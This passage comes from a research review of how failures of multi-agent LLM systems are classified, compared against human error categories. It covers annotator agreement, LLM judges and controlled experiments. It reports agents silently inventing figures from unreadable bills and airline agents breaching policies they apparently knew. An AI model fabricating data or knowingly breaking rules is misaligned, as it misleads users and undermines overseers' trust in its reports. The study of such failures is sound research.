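The two best-known agreement figures are high, with a kappa of 0.88 for MAST and 0.89 for the Microsoft taxonomy, but both come from small samples of the material used to develop the definitions. MAST's figure is based on 15 traces. For the Microsoft taxonomy, Barke and colleagues used 30 runs from the three groups from which they had derived their classes, and none of the held-out runs. Their three pairs of annotators scored 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, and the team then used the remaining disagreements to refine the definitions.

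Agreement was 0.79 on systems that had not been used to build MAST. Colleagues who have worked on a scheme together can apply it in the same way, but a newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse.

Two studies from August 2026 report lower agreement between annotators. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and had three annotators label 536 failed runs. The annotators practised on example runs and then worked independently, using four categories condensed from MAST: a broken constraint, repetition without progress, an unresolved problem with a tool or website, and a conflict between plan, action and outcome. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged, among other things, whether agents had grounded their exchange, which roughly means giving each other complete and confirmed facts. Both studies measure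 agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators.

| Study | What the annotators had to agree on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | 14 failure modes in 15 traces, with definitions revised between rounds | 0.88 |
| MAST | The same modes in traces from unseen systems | 0.79 |
| Barke and colleagues | One of nine classes for the critical failure in 30 runs | 0.89 |
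| Luan and colleagues | One of four primary categories in 536 runs | 0.62 |
| Luan and colleagues | The type of event at the failed step in the same runs | 0.81 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Whether agents had grounded their exchange | 0.40 |

The annotators in the repair study had only four categories to choose from, so one might expect them to agree more often than those who had nine. If the four categories were equally common, a kappa of 0.62 would mean that two annotators chose the same one about seven times in ten. Part of the disagreement probably arises because annotators had to name a primary category. Two people can agree that an agent broke a constraint and repeated itself, but disagree about which matters more.

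A fourth annotator then reviewed every run and could overrule the others. In 21 per cent of runs, the final set of categories differed from the combined list of the first three. Dropping one category that a single person had assigned counts as a difference, so this figure is not an error rate. Some runs are also hard to label. In one, a Magentic-One system made a claim about a distance as if a routing service had supplied it, although no routing result had arrived. The run contains both an unresolved tool problem and an unsupported claim, and the initial and expert diagnoses differed.

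### Agreement on the step

A recoding also depends on which step the annotator picks, because an early step may contain a bad plan and a later step may contain a slip. In the repair study, all three annotators chose the same step in 74 per cent of runs, and at least two agreed in 96 per cent.

Agreement was far lower when In, Kim and colleagues asked three experts to mark every step that helped cause a failure (*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). The experts read 289 logs, which took about 346 hours of work. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16 per cent, two marked 28 per cent and only one marked 56 per cent.

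The annotators in the two studies had different tasks. Those in the repair study looked for the earliest step at which someone could usefully intervene, and they shared guidance on how to find it. The experts reading the 289 logs could mark as many steps as they liked and were deliberately given no guidance on what a correct run should look like. The counting method also makes their disagreement look larger, because it leaves out the steps that all the experts considered harmless and counts a step marked by three people only once. At least one other expert supported about 65 per cent of the individual marks.

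No amount of training for the analysts would remove all of this disagreement. In and colleagues describe a task where one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The first analyst sees a wrong choice of strategy, which in Reason's terms is a mistake. The second sees nothing wrong until a later step, where the failure could be a slip.

The definition of failure can also change which step gets labeled. Barke and colleagues compared one of their labels with an older label for the same run in the Who&When dataset. The older label marked a failed attempt by the web-browsing agent, but the orchestrator recovered by switching to the agent that handles files. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an invented file path. Both labels mark real errors, but only the invented path fits the definition of a critical failure.

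### LLM judges

People cannot read thousands of long traces, so most large counts depend on an LLM judge. The judge that labelled the 1,642 MAST traces reached a kappa of 0.58 against human experts when it had only the category definitions, and 0.77 when its prompt also included labelled examples. The examples evidently conveyed some of the experts' practice that the definitions left out.

The same judge had an accuracy of 94 per cent, but this overstates how well it identifies failures. The judge decides separately on each of 14 modes, and most modes are absent from most traces. If an expert finds only step repetition in a trace and the judge finds only task derailment, they still agree about the other 12 modes, so the judge scores 12/14, or 86 per cent, despite naming the wrong failure. Together, 94 per cent accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 imply that chance alone would produce about 74 per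 cent agreement. *Ask Your Advisor* reports 87.5 per cent agreement on the exact main mode, which is a harder test because one label out of 14 has to match.

Judges have more trouble with fine distinctions. Pitre and colleagues gave off-the-shelf models whole debates and asked them for labels without the structured steps of their own annotation process. The models sometimes identified the broad categories but were weak on the 26 detailed classes, especially when a label required them to link a failure to a particular turn or decide whether a later answer had repaired an earlier error. Finding a critical failure requires the same kinds of judgement.

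Judges can also disagree when they have identical material. For *MAESTRO*, a test suite for multi-agent systems, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three judge models the same final answers, correct answers and failure definitions. In one case, a system apologised that its tools could not determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly. GPT-OSS-120B labelled this an empty answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled it a wrong fact. If the system had no suitable tool, the failure would be neither a slip nor a mistake in the human categories, because no agent erred.

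These judges often missed timeouts and software exceptions because they had no record of what happened while the system was running. Ma and colleagues describe a run in which the system kept producing the correct answer inside an endless review loop but never delivered it. A judge that finds the right answer in the history may label such a run a success. The first question in the recoding used here is whether an agent erred at all, and a judge without the runtime record cannot answer it reliably.

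Running one judge several times does not solve the problem, because it can give the same wrong label each time. In the test with 289 logs, different models disagreed with each other much more than repeated samples of one model did. In and colleagues also scored the models on whether they ranked the steps that most experts had marked above the other steps, where 1 is a perfect score. On the longer logs, random guessing scored 0.13, the best single model scored 0.44 with three samples, and the best group of three different models scored 0.50 with one sample each.

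They conclude that models attribute failures effectively once the benchmark allows for several reasonable answers. The scores are clearly better than chance, but "effectively" seems generous for 0.44. Scoring one expert against the other two would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the models and how much to the question itself.

### What a percentage means

The MAST paper prints three different distributions of failures, each from a different sample:

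| Sample | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of 1,642 traces | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Second sample | 37% | 31% | 31% |
| Third sample | 42% | 37% | 21% |

System design ranks first in every sample. The other two categories tie in one sample and are 16 points apart in another, so a developer deciding whether to improve communication or checking would reach different conclusions from those two samples.

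Some of this instability comes from the agents. Luan and colleagues reran each failed task three times from the beginning, with the model's randomness setting at zero. The recorded failure recurred in 68 per cent of reruns, but only 41 per cent of the failures recurred all three times. Rerunning solved the task in at most 6.9 per cent of cases within three attempts, so most of the reruns that didn't repeat the recorded failure must have failed in a different way. A failure label may therefore not apply to another run of the same system on the same task.

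Small samples add more uncertainty. Misread tool output was the critical failure in 14 of the 42 Flash runs in the Microsoft collection, or 33.3 per cent. Even with perfect labels and a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent.

Labelling errors distort rare classes most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs contain a certain failure, and a judge finds 40 of them but also wrongly flags 50 of the other 950. Its accuracy is 94 per cent, the same as the MAST judge's, but it flags 9 per cent of runs when only 5 per cent contain the failure, and more than half of its flags are false. Most of the labels for a rare mode such as information withholding, which accounts for 0.8 per cent of MAST labels, could be false positives of this kind.

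A figure such as MAST's 13.2 per cent for reasoning-action mismatch therefore measures how often one judge gave that label in one collection of runs, not how likely an agent is to fail that way. Gaps of a few points between classes mean little, as do comparisons between studies with different tasks or judges. Large gaps within a single study are more reliable. For example, the Microsoft annotators found 52 critical misreadings of tool output and one critical invalid call, and no plausible amount of disagreement would reverse that order.

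### Whether independent taxonomies converge

If several teams independently arrived at the same failure classes, that would be stronger evidence for the classes than any one team's kappa. *Beyond the Leaderboard* makes this argument for its six clusters, derived from 27 papers. It points out that MAST, ToolScan and a taxonomy of errors in testing web interfaces draw overlapping distinctions, even though they came from unrelated annotation efforts.

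The argument is partly circular, because the synthesis built its clusters by merging the categories in those papers, so the clusters were bound to resemble them. Only six of the 27 papers propose or test a failure taxonomy. Some of the matches are also loose. For example, the synthesis maps MAST's three headings onto its clusters for multi-agent coordination and benchmark validity, but MAST classifies agents' errors, while benchmark validity concerns flaws in tests, such as answers that have leaked into training data. The synthesis says that it is a narrative review and that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

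The overlap between the two tool-error schemes is better evidence. Both distinguish choosing the wrong tool from filling in a tool's arguments incorrectly. But that distinction follows from the structure of a tool call, so any careful reader would probably find it.

A more direct test is to build taxonomies automatically for different systems and compare them. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) does this with AdaMAST, a method partly from the team behind MAST. Language models read a system's traces, propose failure classes, and merge or drop them. Four LLM annotators then label unseen traces, and the method accepts the taxonomy only if their kappa reaches 0.75. Otherwise it edits the classes and tries again. The researchers acknowledge that reaching this threshold shows only that the classes are consistent, so they also compared them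 with human labels.

For that comparison they used 117 of the TRAIL traces, on which four experts had marked errors. A panel of four models labelled the traces twice with the same prompts, once using TRAIL's 20 categories and once using the classes AdaMAST had derived from the traces. The panel's agreement with the experts on broad failure areas, measured by kappa, was 0.52 with TRAIL's categories and 0.68 with the derived classes. It was 0.73 under a fuller procedure, in which the models also had to point to passages in the trace and discuss their disagreements.

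Oddly, models matched the experts better with a vocabulary the experts had never used. One likely reason is that AdaMAST wrote its definitions for these traces, whereas TRAIL's also had to cover software repair. Definitions written by models may also be easier for other models to apply. Either way, the result supports the broad areas, but the detailed classes need separate evidence.

The detailed classes vary a great deal. Cemri and colleagues derived taxonomies for six kinds of task and measured the overlap between each pair as the number of shared classes divided by the number of distinct classes across both. The average was 0.14, about the overlap between two lists of 20 classes that share five. When they grouped the classes into general families, the overlap rose to 0.50. Some of the variation follows from how the systems work. The taxonomy for a design with many specialised agents had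 13 classes tied to particular roles, while the one for a simple pair of solver and checker had none. Some may come from how the classes were worded, and comparing two taxonomies derived separately from the same system would show how much.

The case for convergence is also weaker because some of the studies share categories and data. The repair study took its categories from MAST, and *Ask Your Advisor* uses MAST's modes unchanged. Magentic-One runs appear in the Microsoft collection, in the repair study and among the 289 logs with three expert readings. Many of the runs in these datasets, including the 117 from TRAIL, come from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Different teams may find similar failures because they are studying the same few systems on the same few tasks. The Microsoft taxonomy is the most independent of the later schemes, since its annotators derived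 their classes from traces without starting from a list.

Having a taxonomy may matter more in practice than which one is used. Cemri and colleagues had a coding agent pause at set points and check its recent work for errors. It solved 25 of 50 tasks without these checks, 30 with checks in its own words, 34 with MAST's list and 35 with the list derived for it. The results for the two lists differ by one task, and each version ran only once.

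Agreement on broad families is of limited help for the recoding, because the families mostly match stages of a run rather than kinds of human error.

### Judging agents and people by the same standard

Human error is also hard to assess consistently, as the nuclear analysts and the study of junior doctors' prescribing errors showed, so it would be unfair to expect more of agent labels. A kappa from a hospital or an airline would still be hard to compare with the figures for agents, because kappa depends on the number of classes, how common each one is and how practiced the coders are. A fair test would have the same coders sort both accident reports and agent traces with HFACS or with Reason's classes.

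The two kinds of coder also start with different evidence. Someone classifying an aviation accident usually works from a report in which investigators have already selected and interpreted the evidence, though those investigators may have interviewed the pilot. Someone annotating an agent's failure can have every message and tool call in order, but can only infer the agent's reasons from what the model wrote.

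Annotators in the repair study agreed more on the type of event at the failed step (0.81) than on the kind of failure (0.62), perhaps because the log records the event, while the kind of failure has to be interpreted. Assigning failures to Reason's classes takes a further interpretation, which the existing labels would not provide even if annotators agreed on them perfectly. For example, three annotators can agree that an agent broke the shop's policy by refunding a clearance lamp, and agree on the step where it happened, but be unable to tell from the trace whether the model could have applied the policy correctly.

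## Controlled studies of whether the agent knew better and did what it intended

An experimenter can settle some questions that failure labels leave open by supplying part of the solution in advance. If the prompt contains the right plan, a failure can't be due to bad planning. A separate test of the model's knowledge can similarly rule out ignorance. Most of the available experiments test only one of these factors at a time, on tasks much simpler than real work.

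### A correct rule and a contrary decision

Wang's poker study checks more links between knowledge and action than the other studies do. In the test where the model wrote its two estimates, its rule and its decision on four separate lines, a program simulated each hand 500 times to estimate the real chance of winning, so the study could check the model's estimates separately from how the model used them.

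Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the reference move in 62 per cent of its decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before answering, took the same test. The table covers the errors in which all four lines were readable, 653 for Haiku and 466 for DeepSeek.

| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning was off by more than 15 points | 37.8% | 51.5% |
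| Decision did not follow from the model's own rule and plausible numbers | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close call near the threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

The wrong estimates look like knowledge-based mistakes, because the model had to judge an unfamiliar position without the means to calculate it. Some of the close calls may not be errors, because the study compares them with a simple threshold rule rather than optimal play.

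The decisions that contradicted the model's own premises are harder to classify. They are probably rule-based mistakes, in which a rule of thumb such as "don't raise with a weak hand" displaced a better rule. Haiku decided to call just after writing down the right rule, even though its stated chance of winning was on average 19 percentage points above the threshold for raising. Almost all of these errors were too cautious, which also fits this explanation. They weren't ordinary slips, because the models almost always made the move they had announced.

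A strong habit could also produce one-sided errors. If calling is the usual move in the model's training data, the model might announce a call whatever its reasoning supported, and Reason counts such intrusions of habit as slips. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically halved these errors, but that instruction could have weakened either a habit or a competing rule. The model's written reasons, such as the hand's "marginal strength", point to a competing rule if they reflect what drove the decision. The errors are therefore probably better classed as rule-based mistakes.

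Supplying the rule did not reliably improve play. In the main experiment, Haiku matched the reference in 54.6 per cent of decisions with the rule in its prompt and 53.1 per cent with a minimal prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse with the rule, matching the reference in 49.3 per cent of decisions with it and 55.9 per cent with the minimal prompt. One would expect this if the models' main problem was not ignorance of the rule.

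Haiku misapplied rules in 11.3 per cent of its readable decisions, and DeepSeek in 3.1 per cent. DeepSeek completed the required lines in only 62 per cent of its responses, though Wang thinks the difference between the models is too large for the missing responses to explain. Giving DeepSeek a calculator for the odds would improve its play more than telling it to follow the rule.

### Rules that work in isolation

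Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, found a similar gap in agents doing more realistic work. They examined 142 failed runs by three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3) on tasks in airline service, retail service, file management, customer records and medical records. They split each task into subtasks and marked the first one that went wrong. For example, judging whether a booking may be changed and changing it were separate subtasks, so a bad judgement and a badly executed change got different labels.

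Many of the agents failed at easy operations. One collected the right handling times for a set of customer-service cases and then miscalculated their average. When the researchers gave the model only the list of times, it consistently got the average right.

The models also broke rules they could apply correctly in isolation, such as the airline's policy on changing a booking, which depends on the time of purchase, the cabin and the customer's membership. Breaches of such rules accounted for 21 per cent of GPT-4.1's airline failures, 42 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's and 50 per cent of o3's. The models changed bookings they should have left alone and refused changes that the policy allowed.

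Song and colleagues attribute these failures to distraction by other material in the context, but their evidence for this is weak. They don't say how many operations they retested or how often the model succeeded. Asking a question in isolation removes the distracting material, but it also shows the model which rule matters. Similarly, a nurse asked to explain the rule for late doses in a quiet office gets a reminder that she wouldn't get on the ward. A better test would keep the question the same and gradually add irrelevant material.

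The retests make ignorance an unlikely explanation for the failures they covered, but they don't show whether the agent made a lapse or a rule-based mistake. In people, distraction often causes a lapse by making them forget what they intended to do, as when a nurse returns from an interruption and misses the next patient. The agent's policy was still in its prompt, so its failure is closer to Reason's example of the letter left on the hall table. The failure would be a lapse if the agent had noted that it must check the cabin and then didn't, and a rule-based mistake if it never planned the check or misread the policy. The published labels don't distinguish the two.

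Another failure in the same study is more clearly a lapse. Agents working with files sometimes lost track of which folder they were in and ran commands in the wrong one, much as an interrupted person loses their place in a procedure. This accounted for 23 per cent of file-system failures with GPT-4.1 and 29 per cent with GPT-4.1 mini, but about 10 per cent with o3.

The remedy was to move work from the agent into its tools. One tool reported the new location after every change of folder. The product tool returned its list sorted by price, and the booking tool rejected forbidden changes and marked which bookings the customer could change. Success rates rose by an average of 11.8 points on the tasks the researchers had analysed and 7.0 points on tasks they had set aside.

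On the analysed airline tasks, GPT-4.1's errors in processing tool output fell from five to two, and on the retail tasks they fell from five to one. Its breaches of airline rules stayed at three. These counts are very small, but they don't clearly support the remedy for broken rules, which was the remedy the isolation test pointed to most directly.

### Carrying out a supplied plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues put all the necessary knowledge and the whole plan in the prompt, so that only execution could fail. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

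A simple calculation shows why small error rates matter here. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects itself, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

H is about 69 steps when p = 0.99 and about 693 when p = 0.999, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a run about ten times as long.

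The models did worse than this calculation would predict from their accuracy on the first turn. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on that turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. (In this test the models answered without writing out any reasoning.) Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. An early error did not automatically make later turns wrong, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total.

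The models could look up words or add two numbers almost perfectly when either was the only task, but they made errors when they had to keep a running total. These are execution errors in Reason's sense almost by construction, because the model had the right plan and could do each part. A wrong total alone doesn't show whether the model added incorrectly, which would be a slip, or lost track of the previous total, which would be a lapse.

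Longer written procedures give a similar result. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy fell from 63 per cent on the shortest to 20 per cent on the longest. It also fell by about 24 points when a step could draw on values from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. On longer procedures, the models more often wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. This looks like the omission of planned steps, which Reason predicted would be the most common kind of human error. The models almost never corrected a wrong answer later in the same response.

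Part of the decline probably reflects a lack of skill. Models did about 35 points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, and some of the multiplication problems produced numbers with more than 190 digits. Few people could do those reliably without a calculator, and failing at them would not be a slip. The count of omitted steps is also approximate, because a program searched the text for numbered steps and would count steps a model did without numbering them as skipped.

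*SciTaRC* (2026), a test with questions about tables in scientific papers, has the same problem of interpretation. It reports that even with a perfect plan, models answered no more than about 49 per cent of the questions correctly. Qwen-Coder, a coding model, failed more than 65 per cent of the questions both with and without the plan, and only about 12 per cent went from wrong to right when it had the plan. The benchmark classifies every failure the plan did not fix as an execution failure, but in Reason's scheme some of those could be knowledge-based mistakes, such as not knowing how to read an unusual table.

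If execution is the weak point, changing how the agent works through a plan should help, and it sometimes does. *LEAD* (2026), which also supplies the strategy in the prompt, found that isolating each step made models more reliable than shortening the context did. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the agent chose one of four types of plan and a program built for that type carried it out. Success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, rose from 48 to 92 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, it rose only from 36 to 44 per cent. This may be because household tasks are more predictable, so making sure no step is missed helps more.

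### Earlier errors in the context

The declining accuracy in the running-total experiment could have come from the length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the answers in the earlier turns with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

With a flawless history, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even their accuracy fell steadily. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of errors probably continues with another error. They contrast this with people, who usually get better at a task as they repeat it. A mistake can rattle a person, but the categories of human error have no class for errors that a record of past errors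 makes more likely.

Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from real agent runs on three benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is loose because they counted runs in which the agent repeated mistakes or misjudged its progress, and either can have other causes.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied a common case in which an agent repeats a tool call that has just failed. Most scaffolds add the failed call and its error message to the context, assuming the model will learn from them. In tests of six small models, this made the models more likely to repeat the call. When a model had four candidate actions, the probability of choosing the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

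To test whether the models had failed to understand the error message, Gumaan replaced it with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without saying whether it had worked. The presence of the call's exact words accounted for 83 per cent of the increase. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect.

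When a person repeats a failed action, they have usually misunderstood why it failed, which makes the error a mistake. The small models' repetition looks more like a habit intrusion, except that the habits Reason describes come from long practice, and here a single failed attempt was enough to cause the repetition. The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents, so the size of the effect may be different in those agents.

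Clearing the failed attempt from the context seems the obvious remedy. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models a task as a series of T tool calls, each with error rate ε, so the chance of completing it is (1 − ε)ᵀ. According to Gumaan, fitting this model to results on software bugs gave an error rate 7.1 times as high when an earlier failure was in the context as when the context was clean. If the clean error rate is 2 per cent and the task takes ten calls, a clean attempt succeeds 82 per cent of the time, but a retry with the failure still in the context succeeds only 22 per cent of the time.

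But in Gumaan's experiments, deleting the record of the failure and starting again made exact repetition 2.6 times as common and did not change the success rate. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) also found that a fresh context changed how coding agents failed without making them succeed more often. Removing old turns may have helped in the running-total experiment because every turn there brought a new word. Unlike a person, who would remember what didn't work, an agent that retries the same task from the same starting point has no new information and may well make the same choice again.

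### Identifying the right action and choosing another

Researchers call it a *knowing-doing gap* when a model can say what should be done but doesn't do it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write a correct algorithm for a problem and then fail to carry it out. One remedy it describes is to let ordinary software run the algorithm.

Several studies measure the gap between what an agent knows and what it does with a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. A standard method scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having been tried less often, and the player picks the highest score. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the model had to calculate the scores and then act on them. Its reasoning identified the highest-scoring option 89 per cent of the time, so it was capable of using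 the rule. The study called a choice "greedy" if it was the best-scoring option among those the model had already tried, which distinguishes sticking with familiar options from choosing at random.

*PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test with three options and measured both reasoning and choices. A 7-billion-parameter model reasoned correctly in only 13.7 per cent of steps. In those steps, it chose the right option 41.6 per cent of the time, and further training raised this to 50.3 per cent. Choosing at random would be right a third of the time, so correct reasoning had surprisingly little influence on the model's choices. The poker models' moves, by contrast, nearly always matched their announced decisions. Those models were more capable, and having to write a decision on a marked line before acting may also have helped.

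In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as well as its written output. The model had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid that it could see in full. In three illustrative failures, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but tried to move that way anyway. The reports came from separate queries, so they show that the model could read the grid correctly, but not that it used this information when it moved. If it did, walking into the wall looks like a slip, since it is hard to imagine a plan that required that move.

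The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity. They inferred its preferences from its moves and estimated how far each move fell short of the best one given those beliefs and preferences. This gap shrank from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, although the probes became worse at locating the model on the grid. Reasoning therefore seems to have made the moves fit the model's beliefs better without making those beliefs more precise.

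The estimate is uncertain, however, because it depends on the inferred preferences. Before reasoning, these preferences predicted only 29 per cent of the moves in new situations, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. After reasoning, they predicted 45 per cent, so part of the apparent improvement may come from a better estimate of what the model preferred.

Okcu and colleagues also tested when the model settles on a move by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing a choice. Typically, it had settled on its final move about halfway through. Where it also announced a choice in words, its preference had stabilised a median of 523 tokens (short pieces of text) before the announcement. The model may therefore have already decided by the time it states a plan. This could explain why plans and actions match so closely in the poker study, and it means that a low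 rate of contradictions reveals little about errors made before the model wrote the plan.

### What newer models change

Reasoning before answering prevents many of the errors in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the wrong answers did not reduce accuracy.

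Reasoning also let models complete much longer runs within one response. Even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning. With at least 80 per cent accuracy, reasoning allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro to complete 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. All three models date from 2025, so today's models can probably go further.

This progress does not extend to every long procedure. In the arithmetic study by Panda and colleagues, Kimi K2.5, released in 2026, was among the models whose accuracy fell by more than 55 points as procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps. The study included no commercial frontier models.

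Newer models also recover from more of their errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues annotated 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop programs (*When to Intervene?*, 2026). In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and returned to the airline's site. This looks like a slip, and the agent caught it as people catch many of theirs, by seeing an unexpected result.

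On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 588 errors in 304 runs and recovered from 45.6 per cent of them. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 343 errors in 339 runs and recovered from 65.9 per cent. The older model therefore left about 1.05 errors per run unrepaired, compared with about 0.35 for the newer one. The study does not break down recovery rates by category of human error, so it can't show whether slips disappear faster than mistakes.

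### People and agents in the same games

None of these experiments includes people. The closest human comparison is in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The dataset contains 144 completed games by 64 people. They compared these with public records of agents playing the same 25 games, including 119 successful runs by Claude and GPT models in specialised scaffolds.

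The annotations distinguish between false conclusions about a game's rules, attempts that fail to reach a stated goal, and inputs that differ from what the player meant to do. The rates below are counts per run.

| Type of error | People, 144 runs | Per run | Agents, 119 runs | Per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False conclusion about a rule | 15 | 0.10 | 593 | 4.98 |
| Failed attempt at a goal | 1,002 | 6.96 | 822 | 6.91 |
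| Input differing from the intended one | 136 | 0.94 | 7 | 0.06 |

People and agents had almost the same number of failed attempts per run and recovered from a similar share of them (91 per cent for people and 89 per cent for agents). Some of these attempts were part of learning an unknown game rather than mistakes in the everyday sense. But people made inputs they didn't intend about 16 times as often per run as agents did, which is as close to a direct count of slips as any of these studies gets.

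Human motor errors probably account for much of it. One participant, for example, clicked just outside a button, saw that nothing happened and moved the pointer slightly. An agent that sends commands as text can specify the wrong position, but it can't make a motor error. The dataset does not separate motor errors from cases in which a person pressed the wrong key because their attention wandered.

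Human runs were also longer, averaging about 950 actions, compared with about 400 for all 250 agent runs in the dataset. The study doesn't give a separate average for the 119 successful runs with scaffolds. If those runs also averaged about 400 actions, people made about one slip per 1,000 actions and agents about 0.15, which reduces the difference from sixteenfold to roughly sevenfold.

The way games were selected and errors labelled adds more uncertainty. The comparison includes only completed games, so it leaves out any slip that ended a run. The researchers used language models to help with the annotation and report accuracy checks on several other kinds of label, but none on the error labels. A slip can also be identified only if the player's intention is known, and neither people nor agents state every intention.

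The counts of false conclusions need even more caution. Agents appeared to draw nearly 50 times as many per run as people did, but agents write their beliefs down as explicit claims in notes and code, where an annotator can check them. People thinking aloud leave much unsaid. People said 79 times that they did not understand a rule, and agents said so 29 times. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference in false conclusions may partly reflect how the agents express their reasoning.

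Agents also abandoned rules they had already worked out, which resembles a lapse. GPT-6 Astra did this in 55 of 221 cases (25 per cent) with the standard interface, which carried its notes forward, and in 4 of 132 cases (3 per cent) with an adapter that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. The two kinds of run left different amounts of evidence, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, such a large difference suggests that forgetting depends heavily on the scaffold, even for a recent model.

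### People and agents at office work

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people and agents on 16 work tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. They hired three qualified people for each task and ran four agents on all 16, giving 48 human and 64 agent runs. People and agents followed similar broad procedures, with 83 per cent of steps matching, but the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower. Successful agents took 88 per cent less time than people on the same tasks.

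The study does not sort errors by intention, so it can't provide rates of slips or mistakes. It does show that on long tasks, people often guarded against errors by going back to the instructions, which agents did not do. The researchers suggest that people may do this because they can't remember all the details, or to check what the next step requires. An agent has the instructions in its context the whole time, but the airline failures in *Aegis* suggest that it needs such a habit too, because having a rule in view was not enough for an agent to apply it.

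Agents also misread instructions and computed the wrong results, for example by grouping data by date when nobody had asked for that. A hurried analyst could make the same mistake. But when some agents could not read scanned bills, they made up plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. People can fabricate data too, but they usually know they are doing it. The agents' written reasoning did not show whether they had any comparable awareness.

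### How the human categories hold up

The experiments support treating execution errors as a real class of agent failure. A model can have the right plan, the necessary facts and the skill for each step and still produce the wrong result, and no one could fully establish this by reading a trace. The experiments give less support to slips in the narrow sense, where an agent announces one action and takes another. Such slips are rare in the poker and ARC-AGI-3 records, which further suggests that MAST's label for reasoning-action mismatch covers more than slips.

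Fewer failures count as knowledge-based mistakes once someone tests whether the agent had the knowledge. The poker model could state the rule it misapplied, and the airline agents could use the policy when given it by itself. Many failures that look like ignorance in a trace, including some of the knowledge gaps in the Terminal-Bench runs, may therefore be rule-based mistakes or lapses. Ignorance is still a likely cause of failure in specialised work such as programming a milling machine, which none of these experiments covers.

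The boundary between lapses and rule-based mistakes is still unclear. When a rule is in the context and the agent doesn't apply it, the experiments can't show whether the agent failed to use the rule or judged that something else mattered more. They also can't rule out a violation, because a model that applies a rule correctly in isolation may have knowingly ignored it during the task. To separate these, an experimenter could repeat the airline task with the policy moved next to the final decision, then with the irrelevant material removed, and then with the agent required to state whether the policy allows the change. Better results from moving the policy or removing the irrelevant material would suggest a lapse. An agent that wrote "not allowed" and changed the booking anyway would have committed a violation. Giving airline staff the same versions would show whether these changes also help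 people.

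## Violations: agents that break rules they know

The airline agents that changed forbidden bookings committed violations only if they knew the policy and ignored it. People who knowingly break rules usually have a reason, and several recent experiments test whether agents do too.

### Why people break rules

Reason describes four main kinds of violation in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*. Routine violations are habitual short cuts that people take when the official way is clumsy and nobody rewards them for following it. His example is the muddy track that walkers make across a park because the planned path takes longer. Optimising violations serve a personal goal unrelated to the task. For example, a bored ship's officer may steer close to another vessel to show off his skill.

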